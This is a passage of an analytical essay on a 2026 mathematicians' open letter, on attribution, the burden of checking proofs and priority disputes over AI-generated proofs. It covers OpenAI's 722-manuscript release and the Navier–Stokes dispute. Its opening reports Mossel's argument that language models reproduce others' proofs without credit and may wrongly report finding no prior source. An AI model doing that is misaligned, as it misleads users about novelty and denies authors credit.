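Elchanan Mossel makes the most general case that the companies' conduct was research misconduct. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), he argues that language models often reproduce other people's proofs and ideas without attribution, which he calls "automated plagiarism". He argues that this can happen without bad intent, because the model has no reliable record of which documents a passage came from. If the model then reports that it could not find the result in a search, the user may conclude that the result is new and unknowingly publish it without citing the original source.

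The evidence for this is stronger for words than for ideas. Mossel cites experiments in which researchers extracted exact passages of training text from models, and expects the same to happen with proofs and research directions. That is plausible, but a model might also rederive a known argument from standard tools, as people often do. Mossel accepts that outsiders usually cannot tell these cases apart, and would require companies to release the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the full record of prompts and responses. OpenAI released a model's narration of the reasoning for the ten results, which is less than the record Mossel asks for.

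Miller was sure that OpenAI had trained its models on the 2016 preprint and asked how else one could explain the similarity between the passages on the Mellin step. The similarity could also arise because both use the same textbook formulas. The European Mathematical Society's rule would apply directly to a person who had read the preprint and then published its idea as new, but if the person had never seen it, the omission would be an ordinary oversight. A model that has processed millions of papers fits neither description well, and its makers may not be able to determine whether a particular paper influenced a particular step.

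Automated plagiarism in Mossel's sense is not by itself misconduct under the federal definition, which requires that someone act at least recklessly. A model has no legal or professional duties, so the reckless party has to be a person or, in ordinary speech, the company. Publishers already assign responsibility this way. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that most of them follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The same post considers a machine that writes mathematics papers without any prompts and names whoever built it as the author.

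OpenAI is therefore responsible for the August citations. It listed itself as the author, and people prepared the manuscripts. In the announcement, it took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but did not mention their attribution. Human authors are responsible for both, and OpenAI could hardly hold itself to the standards of human mathematicians without accepting responsibility for attribution too.

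The remaining question is whether anyone at OpenAI was reckless. The company certainly knew that a model's results might not be new. In October 2025 its vice president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Weil took the post down, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. After that, searching for earlier uses of each main idea was an obvious precaution, and in at least one case a Google search would have been enough.

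But recklessness requires indifference to the risk, and the long reference lists, the credit to Kun and Thom, and the quick revision suggest that OpenAI's staff cared about attribution but missed something. Mathematicians also fairly often leave relevant papers out of their preprints and add them when someone complains, so one such omission is probably not a significant departure from accepted practice. A federal investigator with jurisdiction would most likely call this an error. The case for misconduct is stronger under the European code, because OpenAI's staff used an idea without crediting its source and the code lists inaccurate citation as an unacceptable practice. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, the omission was not plagiarism unless someone made it knowingly, but it did breach the duties to know the related work and to give appropriate credit.

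The European code's ban on misrepresenting achievements could cover the overstatement in the announcement, and the overstatement conflicts fairly clearly with the American society's rule against language that detracts from the work of others. It was not plagiarism, since OpenAI did not claim Kun's or Thom's theorems as its own. Nor was it falsification, which concerns research data and results, because the announcement misdescribed the history of the field. It makes little difference whether a mathematician or a press officer wrote the sentence, because the company published both the announcement and the paper, and far more people read an announcement than a paper of nearly 250 pages.

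### The letter's own argument

None of this reasoning appears in the letter. The paragraph that ends with the charge of research misconduct does not mention citations or plagiarism. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies try to claim results before their competitors, whatever the damage to mathematical understanding.
2. Mathematicians then have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit these results, without pay or credit.
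3. The race bypasses peer review, which takes time and effort.
4. Therefore, AI companies are engaging in research misconduct.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion follows only if racing for results, leaving the checking to others or announcing results before peer review is research misconduct. None of the definitions supports this.

The first premise is mainly about motive. None of the codes forbids wanting to be first, and many mathematicians want the same. This motive would matter only if it led a company to do something a code forbids, such as dropping a citation to look more original, and the signatories did not allege that it had.

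The second premise may describe a real burden, but putting work on other people is not fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The lack of pay does not make it misconduct, since mathematicians ordinarily referee journal papers without pay. A company could reasonably be accused of misconduct if it used someone's corrections in a paper without acknowledgment, but the letter gives no example of this either.

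The third premise is the weakest ground for the charge. Mathematicians routinely post preprints and give talks about results that no journal has reviewed. The relevant professional rules require an author who announces a result to publish the details soon afterwards. In August OpenAI released full written arguments and formal proofs with the announcement, which is more than most mathematicians provide. A company that announced a famous result on social media and withheld the proof would breach these professional rules, but again its conduct would not meet the federal definition of misconduct.

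OpenAI later changed how it released results, which suggests that it took some of this criticism seriously. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that before OpenAI announced three more results in late October, it had already handed the work to outside experts, whom it called "shepherds", to complete.

The letter itself contains no evidence of plagiarism. The Scientific American article it links to does, but that evidence supports a different argument. The article concerns credit for earlier ideas, while the letter's paragraph concerns work that mathematicians do after an announcement.

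The signatories introduced the accusation with the words "To put it bluntly", and they may have meant only that the companies behave badly by the standards of research. In that sense they had a point about OpenAI, whose announcement understated other people's work. But "research misconduct" is the term universities use for offenses that can end a career, and most academics would understand it that way. A charge that OpenAI had failed to give proper credit would have been easier to defend.

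### Anthropic and Google

The letter accuses "AI companies" in general, and its opening paragraph names Anthropic beside OpenAI. But the linked article is entirely about OpenAI, and the signatories gave no example of a missing citation by Anthropic or Google. A few days before August 1, Anthropic had reported cryptographic weaknesses that Claude found using $100,000 worth of tokens, as Willison mentions. The signatories did not mention any problem with the credit given in that report.

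There is some evidence that Google has committed a related fault, overstating how new or valuable its results were. Mossel recalls that Google DeepMind presented its AlphaTensor system in 2022 as having discovered new methods of multiplying matrices, and that other researchers later showed that standard search techniques could find some of them. His second example is a 2023 study in which Google DeepMind claimed 2.2 million new crystal structures from its GNoME system. Experts found that a significant portion were unstable or trivial variations of known compounds. Neither case shows that Google took anyone's ideas without credit, and neither is recent or about the kind of mathematics that the letter discusses.

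The best argument for applying the charge to several companies is Mossel's. If language models generally cannot trace their ideas to sources, then every company that publishes AI-generated proofs runs the same risk of plagiarism. But a shared risk doesn't show that each company has done something wrong, since one may search the literature carefully before publishing and another may not. OpenAI faced a specific complaint, which it partly answered with a statement and two revisions. The letter cited no particular omission by Anthropic or Google that they could explain, dispute or correct.

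## Who checks AI-generated proofs, and at whose cost

Leaving other people to check a result can be unfair to them, even if it isn't research misconduct. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* argued that mathematicians are "compelled to step in" after each announcement by an AI company, without pay or credit, and that the Mathathon would add to this work.

The signatories gave no examples, and the AI results of the preceding months fit their description to varying degrees. The mathematicians who simplified and verified the May disproof of the unit-distance conjecture received public credit for that work. The August results fit the description better. Experts "pored over" the nearly 250-page paper, as Scientific American reported, and found citations that OpenAI had missed. They apparently did this on their own time.

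### What "slop mathematics" could mean

The signatories did not say what makes a hastily produced AI result "slop mathematics". A false proof would qualify, but so might a correct proof that is badly explained or whose result few people care about.

False, obscure and uninteresting proofs put very different burdens on other people. A false proof takes up an expert's time until the expert finds the mistake, and it may mislead others in the meantime. A correct but obscure proof can take even longer, because someone has to work out the idea and rewrite the argument before anyone can build on it. Uninteresting proofs take up little time, since specialists can usually tell from the title and summary that they need not read them. They become a nuisance only when there are too many to sort through quickly.

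### What checking involves

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's answers to an earlier round of the First Proof test, concedes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A formal proof in Lean replaces only part of that review.

| Task | What the expert does | With a complete formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Confirms that the theorem answers the original question and not an easier one | A person must still do this, now for the formal statement too |
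| Structure | Confirms that the intermediate results together imply the theorem | The computer does it |
| Details | Works through each intermediate result, fills in omitted steps and looks for wrong signs or forgotten cases | The computer does it |
| Borrowed theorems | Looks up each cited theorem and confirms that its conditions hold | The computer does it, if those theorems also have formal proofs |
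| Novelty and credit | Searches for earlier versions of the result and of its main ideas | No change |
| Explanation | Works out why the proof succeeds and what else the idea could prove | No change |

Checking the details of a proof usually takes the most time, so a formal proof can spare an expert much of the work. Lean is ordinary software, not an AI model. Its small core program accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules, so readers do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. One mathematician, writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, would never trust a language model's proof without being able to verify it, and so recommended programs like Lean. Non-experts can also help check formal proofs. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the company noze disclaimed any standing to judge OpenAI's August theorems, but anyone with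 a suitable computer can rerun the check on a formal proof.

The formal statement is the weak point. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone left out "positive" when translating this into Lean, a model could "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would rightly accept the disproof, because the altered statement is false. Any number theorist would notice this slip at once, but a statement in modern research can depend on dozens of definitions, and a small mistake in one of them can have the same effect.

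### The release of October 6, 2026

On October 6, four weeks after the letter, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that tested the letter's argument on a much larger scale. It sorted them into 372 groups, one for each problem. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the new internal model that produced them on August 28, and by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

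These results were cheap to produce. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to between $100 and $1,000. It also reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of all the problems attempted.

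The most celebrated result, about the zeta function, shows how much a formal proof can help. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on the line where a coordinate called the real part equals 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin region that gets ever narrower farther from the real axis. The written proof runs to 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, so a number theorist who knows Lean could quickly check that it is the right theorem. Leech and colleagues also point to a replication of the formal check outside OpenAI's repository.

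Other results in the release were harder to assess. One 62-page paper answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new papers from the release. On October 10, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed, so an expert who wanted to check the answer by hand had to read all three papers. One of the supporting papers has a file name dated October 7, so it was apparently still changing after its release.

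Reports differ on how many results had formal proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. A day earlier, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) had given 162 of 722, or 22%. OpenAI had promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, which may explain part of the gap. The two reports may also have counted different things. By either count, most manuscripts had no formal proof. Leech and colleagues said nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

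### Three withdrawals

On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). At least one of the three had a file name dated September 18. If the model wrote it then, OpenAI had more than two weeks to find the error, which came to light within a day of publication. By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level.

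The withdrawals show only that at least three of the 722 manuscripts were defective as published. Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but an error rate has to be estimated from the proofs that have been thoroughly checked, and nobody could have checked 722 manuscripts in a day. Three false proofs would make the rate 5% if experts had properly examined 60 manuscripts by then, and 1% if they had examined 300.

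The sample is also too unusual to extrapolate from. Readers probably started with the famous problems, so mistakes in obscure papers may take longer to surface. All three withdrawals stem from one mistake, so they are closer to one observation than to three. But a formally proved theorem is true if its formal statement is right, so fatal errors could remain only in the other manuscripts, which numbered between 420 and 560 in the first days.

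Some critics complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how often its model failed. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that outsiders knew nothing about this rate and that such a vague report would never pass peer review. The first claim is too strong, because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. But that number shows only how often the model failed to solve a problem. To judge how much checking the manuscripts need, readers would have to know how often the model presents a false proof as correct.

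### Whether the release was slop

In the first days there was little evidence that most of the released proofs were false, and the results interested specialists. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the list contained almost all the major open problems in his field. Some of his colleagues still insisted that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important, a stage he thought he had passed. Roman Sauer, one of the letter's early signatories, found that the solutions to two very different problems used a technique of his, and called those solutions "deeply creative".

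The complaint about bad explanations has better support. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Henry Wilton, another early signatory, listed three problems he cared about a lot and mentioned at least ten others. After a cursory look at the write-ups, he wrote that their quality varied wildly and that checking and digesting them all would take months. OpenAI more or less conceded the point by promising better citations and exposition in future releases.

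A formal proof does not help much here, because it can establish that a theorem is true without helping readers understand why. Another AI model might explain a proof or look for mistakes in it, but someone would have to judge the answer. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing that result without a complete expert audit.

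### Whether mathematicians are unfairly burdened

Human mathematicians also post many preprints that are wrong, obscure or dull, and few of these come with a formal proof. But a person who writes a long proof has normally spent months on it, which gives readers some reason to take it seriously. An AI-generated proof that cost a few hundred dollars gives them no such reason. A person can also answer questions about a proof afterwards, whereas readers had no access to the model behind the October papers, and OpenAI supplied summaries of its reasoning for only ten results.

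Refereeing also depends on a rough balance. If each paper needs two referees, a mathematician who writes one paper a year and reviews two others does a fair share. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 reviews. OpenAI did not submit them to journals, and Wilton criticized the company for this because it made the results harder for mathematicians to digest. Submitting them would have created more work for referees, at least at first. But a journal editor can return an unreadable paper and make the author rewrite it. When a company posts the same paper in its own online repository, readers have to do that work themselves or give up.

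Nobody has to read AI-generated proofs, so the letter's word "compelled" is an exaggeration if it means a duty. The Association for Human Mathematics, which protested against the October release, complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) replied by imagining the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked for his bizarre new identities. Ramanujan was an unknown clerk in India when he sent Hardy pages of startling formulas, mostly without proofs. Hardy could have ignored them, and mathematics gained a great deal because he did not. But Hardy did not have to make sense of the formulas alone, because Ramanujan moved to Cambridge and worked with him for years.

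Specialists can't easily ignore these proofs. Someone in the middle of a project on the Cannon conjecture, one of the problems Wilton named, can hardly carry on without finding out whether OpenAI's paper is right, because until then they can't safely rely on the result or treat the problem as open. This pressure falls on the few people who know each problem best, who are also the only ones who can check an informal proof of it reasonably quickly.

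Mathematicians also welcome some of the work, because they want the ideas in new proofs and can use the ones they understand in their own papers. Aaronson had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could do all sorts of new things with them. So not every hour spent on the October release should count as unpaid labor for OpenAI. The signatories had a stronger complaint about the hours spent finding errors and deciphering bad write-ups, because OpenAI could have done that work before publication.

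OpenAI can afford to pay for the checking. If an expert needs two weeks for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, checking them all would take about 29 years of full-time work and cost about $5.8 million at $100 an hour. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but it is not a large sum for a company that, as TechSpot reported, had spent millions of dollars on computing for its Navier–Stokes result alone. With the October release, OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on major results produced by AI. Ten days later it pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026). This money may help mathematicians understand the results, but it does not necessarily reach the people who did the checking in October.

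Money cannot quickly produce more experts, however. A narrow subject may have only a handful of people who can referee a hard paper, and they will be overwhelmed if several such papers arrive on the same day, even if they are paid. Formal proofs help them more directly. In November Quanta Magazine reported that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them into a language such as Lean, was changing mathematics. If companies supply a formal proof with each result, mathematicians will spend less time looking for errors, and most of their remaining work will be confirming the statement, finding the sources and explaining the idea.

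### The Mathathon's share of the burden

The Mathathon would have added much less to the burden of checking proofs than OpenAI did in October. If each of its hundred teams had written one manuscript, the total would have been about a seventh of OpenAI's release. The teams also had to defend their results before judges, which would at least have discouraged them from submitting proofs that none of their members could explain.

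Each manuscript, however, might well have been less reliable. OpenAI's unreleased model failed on more than nine problems in ten, and the teams would presumably have used weaker public models, although with far more money per problem. Much of a team's job would have been to recognize failed attempts. If a hundred attempts produced nine correct proofs and ten false ones that looked convincing, more than half of the apparent proofs would be false. An experienced specialist could catch many of the false ones before showing them to anyone, but the signatories had reason to doubt that undergraduates could do so in 40 hours. Requiring a formal proof with every claimed solution would have removed most of this risk, though formalizing a long argument would have taken up part of the weekend.

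The letter objects that teams did not have to post their results on arXiv. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a result that stays private creates no checking work for outsiders. The worst outcome would have been for a team or sponsor to claim publicly to have solved a well-known problem without releasing a full paper for specialists to examine. Requiring preprints would have prevented that, but it would also have given other people up to a hundred more papers to read.

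The organizers planned to hold back some prizes until mathematicians had verified the results, but this depended on the work that the signatories said nobody pays for. The organizers could have hired referees and named them in advance, but they would have needed cash, and their sponsors had mainly given AI credits.

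## Priority: reaching a result while others are working on it

Announcing a proof can hurt mathematicians who were about to prove the same result. Priority, which is recognition for being first to reach a result, normally goes to whoever first makes a complete proof public, so the date on a preprint can decide it. Scooping others means publishing a result before them while knowing they are close to it. In an independent discovery, two groups reach the same result without using each other's work, and they usually share the credit if their dates are close. Even a completely original proof can be a scoop if whoever published it knew that a rival had nearly finished.

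The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* says that mathematicians "take care not to scoop other mathematicians at the last mile" and that AI companies have not followed this practice, but it gives no example. It also warns, again without an example, that the Mathathon could force people to drop their projects abruptly if a team reached the result first.

### How strong the custom is

The mathematical societies' codes protect other people's ideas, including unpublished ones, but they have no rule against using one's own ideas to reach a result first. In its guidelines, the American Mathematical Society does not ask researchers to slow down for a colleague, but it suggests that joint authorship may sometimes be desirable when independent researchers find that they have proved the same thing.

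The custom is therefore a courtesy, and mathematicians have not always followed it. In 2013 James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, and Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, independently found the same new method for studying gaps between prime numbers. Tao did not publish his version, and most of the credit went to Maynard, who later won a Fields Medal too.

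A less happy case began in 1948, when Atle Selberg found a formula about primes and Paul Erdős heard of it through a colleague. Erdős used it to prove a further result, which Selberg then used to complete the first elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how often primes occur. They disagreed about whether to publish together, published separately, and never fully reconciled. Two cases are too few to tell how common either kind of behavior is, but the dispute between Selberg and Erdős is well known enough that the signatories should have described the custom more cautiously.

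### What it means for a fluid to blow up

The best-documented quarrel over scooping in 2026 concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side adds the effects of the pressure p, viscosity (internal friction) with strength ν, and an outside force f, such as the push of a propeller. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed.

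The velocity appears twice in the term (u·∇)u, so fast motion can speed itself up. In a simpler equation, a quantity y that grows at the rate y gets very large but stays finite at every moment. If it instead grows at the rate y² and starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at time t = 1. Mathematicians call this blowing up, or developing a singularity. In a fluid, viscosity counteracts this by smoothing out the motion, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether it always prevents blowup.

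The speed can become infinite even if the total energy does not. Suppose the fastest part of the flow doubles its speed while its width halves in every direction. Its energy per unit of volume quadruples, but its volume falls to an eighth, so it holds half as much energy as before. Real fluids consist of molecules, so they can't do this indefinitely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the result has no immediate practical consequences.

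In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description offers four statements to prove. In statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth if there is no outside force. In C and D, it can break down under a smooth force, meaning one without jumps or kinks of any kind.

Most researchers looked for a blow-up using computer simulations. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, developed a method that didn't use computers. They built a solution from infinitely many layers that together produce a singularity, though no layer does so alone. By 2023 the method worked for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but adding up the layers made the outside force rough. To use the method for the prize problem, someone had to keep the force smooth and add viscosity.

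### Two groups on the same route

About a year before the letter, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Both described the collaboration as personal, not institutional. They used language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to Scientific American, they reached a blow-up for the Euler equations on August 15. Their force was smooth. By August 22 they had a formal proof in Lean. They planned to spend more time on a readable version, because the first proof the models wrote was, in Buckmaster's words, "the most horrendous I have ever read".

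OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start of the company's effort to September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI put a new internal model to work on all the open problems, assigning Navier–Stokes statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. As a side effort, nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations without an outside force and found a blow-up in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used its coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups.

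The successful group used about 10,000 agents. They had a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The proof establishes statements C and D. In it, a fluid starts at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. That is more than the combined credits Anthropic and OpenAI had promised the Mathathon's hundred teams.

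Just before midnight on Monday, September 7, Buckmaster posted three papers with Alpöge and a statement about OpenAI's conduct. They had moved up the release after OpenAI heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers could "only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later.

This chronology supports the letter's complaint about races better than anything in the letter. Two researchers who wanted to explain their work properly published an unreadable paper because they feared that a company would get ahead of them. The chronology also complicates the complaint, since mathematicians, not a company, produced the slop.

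### What each side said about the calls

On September 6, after OpenAI had verified its proof, Buckmaster and Bubeck had two calls without Alpöge. Their accounts agree on more than the headlines suggested.

Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's removal as an author. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck answers that he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. The two sides had discussed making Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. Both accounts can be true if Buckmaster meant the rewritten proof. Buckmaster declined OpenAI's offer, which on either account would have given him a share of a historic result and left out his partner, Alpöge.

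Bubeck had a reason beyond rivalry. He said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He also wanted to let them try OpenAI's internal model on the remaining step to Navier–Stokes, but did not know how to give a competitor's employee access. His concern about sharing the model was fair, but it does less to justify keeping someone's name off a paper.

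**The alleged threat.** When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat and recalled Bubeck adding that he did not have to be nice. Bubeck said the call had turned hostile and that he was asking why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations. He apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had withdrawn the remark immediately. The two agree that Bubeck made the remark about a career but disagree about what he meant, and without a recording nobody else can judge his tone.

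Bubeck's first message to Alpöge described the proof as made "with very little human input". Buckmaster said in his statement that this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's own account is closer to Buckmaster's description, since it includes choosing variants, transferring agents and exchanging ideas between groups. But directing the agents is different from doing the mathematics, and Bubeck said nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

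OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended Bubeck and said the company had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest them for the prize. No independent body has examined either account of the calls.

### Who was first, and for what

OpenAI recognized the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a force and claimed Navier–Stokes for itself. It said it would not seek the $1 million, which the Clay Institute would not have paid quickly in any case. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

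Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Both groups owed their approach to the pair, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. OpenAI's 166-page paper discusses the pair's work, but the company's public announcement did not name them. Its August announcement had a more serious version of the same fault.

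It later became less clear who had finished the problem. On September 21 Howlett reported, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Buckmaster and Alpöge evidently had not abandoned the subject after OpenAI's announcement. On November 21 they posted a new write-up, made with the help of AI, that closed the loophole, according to Shaw (2026) in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*.

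### Why the letter is not about Navier–Stokes

The letter doesn't mention Navier–Stokes, Buckmaster or Alpöge. Proofs and Prompts received it on September 8, the day of OpenAI's announcement and less than a day after Buckmaster's statement. Most of it presumably predates both. Its authors may have heard the previous week's rumors, but Chu had been making similar complaints about OpenAI since the August results.

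Press accounts made the Buckmaster dispute and the letter look more connected than they were. In *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 told Buckmaster's story first, wrote that it had touched a long-standing discontent among mathematicians, and then turned directly to the letter. A reader could easily conclude that the Caltech mathematicians were responding to OpenAI's treatment of him. The dispute may well have brought in some of the 771 signatures counted on September 10, since the letter was already public on September 9. But it can't have been the reason for the letter's general argument, and the signatories didn't cite OpenAI's conduct toward Buckmaster as evidence.

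The dispute is still useful for testing their idea of scooping, which covers several situations that call for different judgments.

### When two groups have no contact

Within three hours of Buckmaster's post, a third group announced work on the Euler equations. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and two colleagues had spent much of the year looking for a singularity that forms without an outside force, using a neural network trained to satisfy the laws of physics. Their method was different, and they said they had only just seen the other announcement. *The Navier-Stokes Week*, eChai Ventures' compilation of public posts, records Tao's caution that the group still lacked a rigorous proof of stability.

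When two groups work on the same problem without knowing about each other, neither does anything wrong. The group that finishes second may lose much of the credit, but it had no claim on the problem. Calling this a scoop would make every independent discovery an offense. Most Mathathon teams would have been in this position, because students who pick a problem for a weekend seldom know who else is working on it.

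The signatories could rightly reply that the harm is real even if nobody is to blame, but whether a project has to end depends on the project and the person. Buckmaster and Alpöge carried on. Martínez-Zoroa said it "would have been nice to do this ourselves" but was happy for Buckmaster. All three are established researchers, and a doctoral student whose thesis consists of one theorem has much less to fall back on. Tao made this point by imagining a history in which today's AI companies existed while mathematicians were closing in on results about the gaps between primes, and Maynard left the field.

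AI makes such losses more likely because it leaves mathematicians less time to respond. A mathematician who hears that a rival has started on the same problem usually has months to finish, change direction or propose a collaboration, but OpenAI's agents finished in less than four days.

### When a group hears that a problem is about to fall

OpenAI had heard a mostly false rumor before it started. One widely read post predicted that Anthropic's model Claude had solved Navier–Stokes. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumor and found that none of the people spreading it at OpenAI could name a source outside the company. The real result concerned the Euler equations and came from two people working on their own behalf.

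Even a garbled rumor is very useful to someone with a large computing budget. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million. A company that gives itself a 1% chance of success would expect to spend $500 million per solution, and would probably not try. If news that somebody else has succeeded raises the estimate to 50%, the expected cost drops to $10 million. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, mathematicians should credit even unpublished and announced results, because it helps to know whether something is true, however one found out. OpenAI met that standard when it stated publicly that a rumor about the pair had prompted its effort.

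It is less certain whether the rumor also included the method. The economist Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto, who defended OpenAI against the charge of training on the pair's prompts, wrote that OpenAI had pursued a path partly because of rumors about a strategy that might work. OpenAI mentioned only rumors of solved problems. It assigned agents to all four official statements, and C and D include an outside force, so some agents would have tried one even without a tip.

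It was fair for OpenAI to try the problem. Altman said the company was curious whether its model could do what Anthropic's had supposedly done, and repeating a solved problem harms no one. The courtesy the letter describes became relevant once OpenAI knew whose work the rumor was about and how far along it was. On September 3, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the work was his and Alpöge's and that they would post it shortly. According to Buckmaster, the person who replied asked for details to avoid competing and offered computing time, but did not mention that OpenAI's agents had been running for two days. That person may not have known.

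By September 6 Bubeck certainly knew that the pair had solved Euler and were trying to get from there to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published two days later. That fits the definition of scooping, even though the company contacted them first, offered to coordinate and let them go ahead with Euler. A mathematician with a finished proof would rarely wait a year for a competitor. But waiting a few weeks would have let the pair write their papers properly, and OpenAI, which did not want the prize, would have lost little except publicity.

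### When a company may have learned from a rival's prompts

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster said he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. In the same statement he stressed that he did not know whether the model had used the data and was "not accusing anyone of anything". According to 华尔街见闻, he later still had no evidence but thought the method of the proof and the order of events strongly suggested that the model had used it.

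OpenAI has consistently denied that anyone looked at the pair's work. Its researcher Noam Brown added that the agents had run on secure computers without live access to the web. The company changed its answer about whether the pair's data had influenced its models through training. On September 8 it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI told the New York Times a day later that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system.

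Both statements can be true because the second covers only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's, and goes back only to early July. That period includes the August 15 breakthrough and everything the pair wrote afterwards, which would have been by far the most useful material. Buckmaster described progress in the earlier months as slow. If the denial is accurate, it removes most but not all of the suspicion.

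Buckmaster also pointed out that OpenAI had begun training the model on August 28, after he and Alpöge had their result, and asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to scoop that customer. There was time for their drafts to reach the model, but the date doesn't show that they did, since OpenAI could have collected the training data long before.

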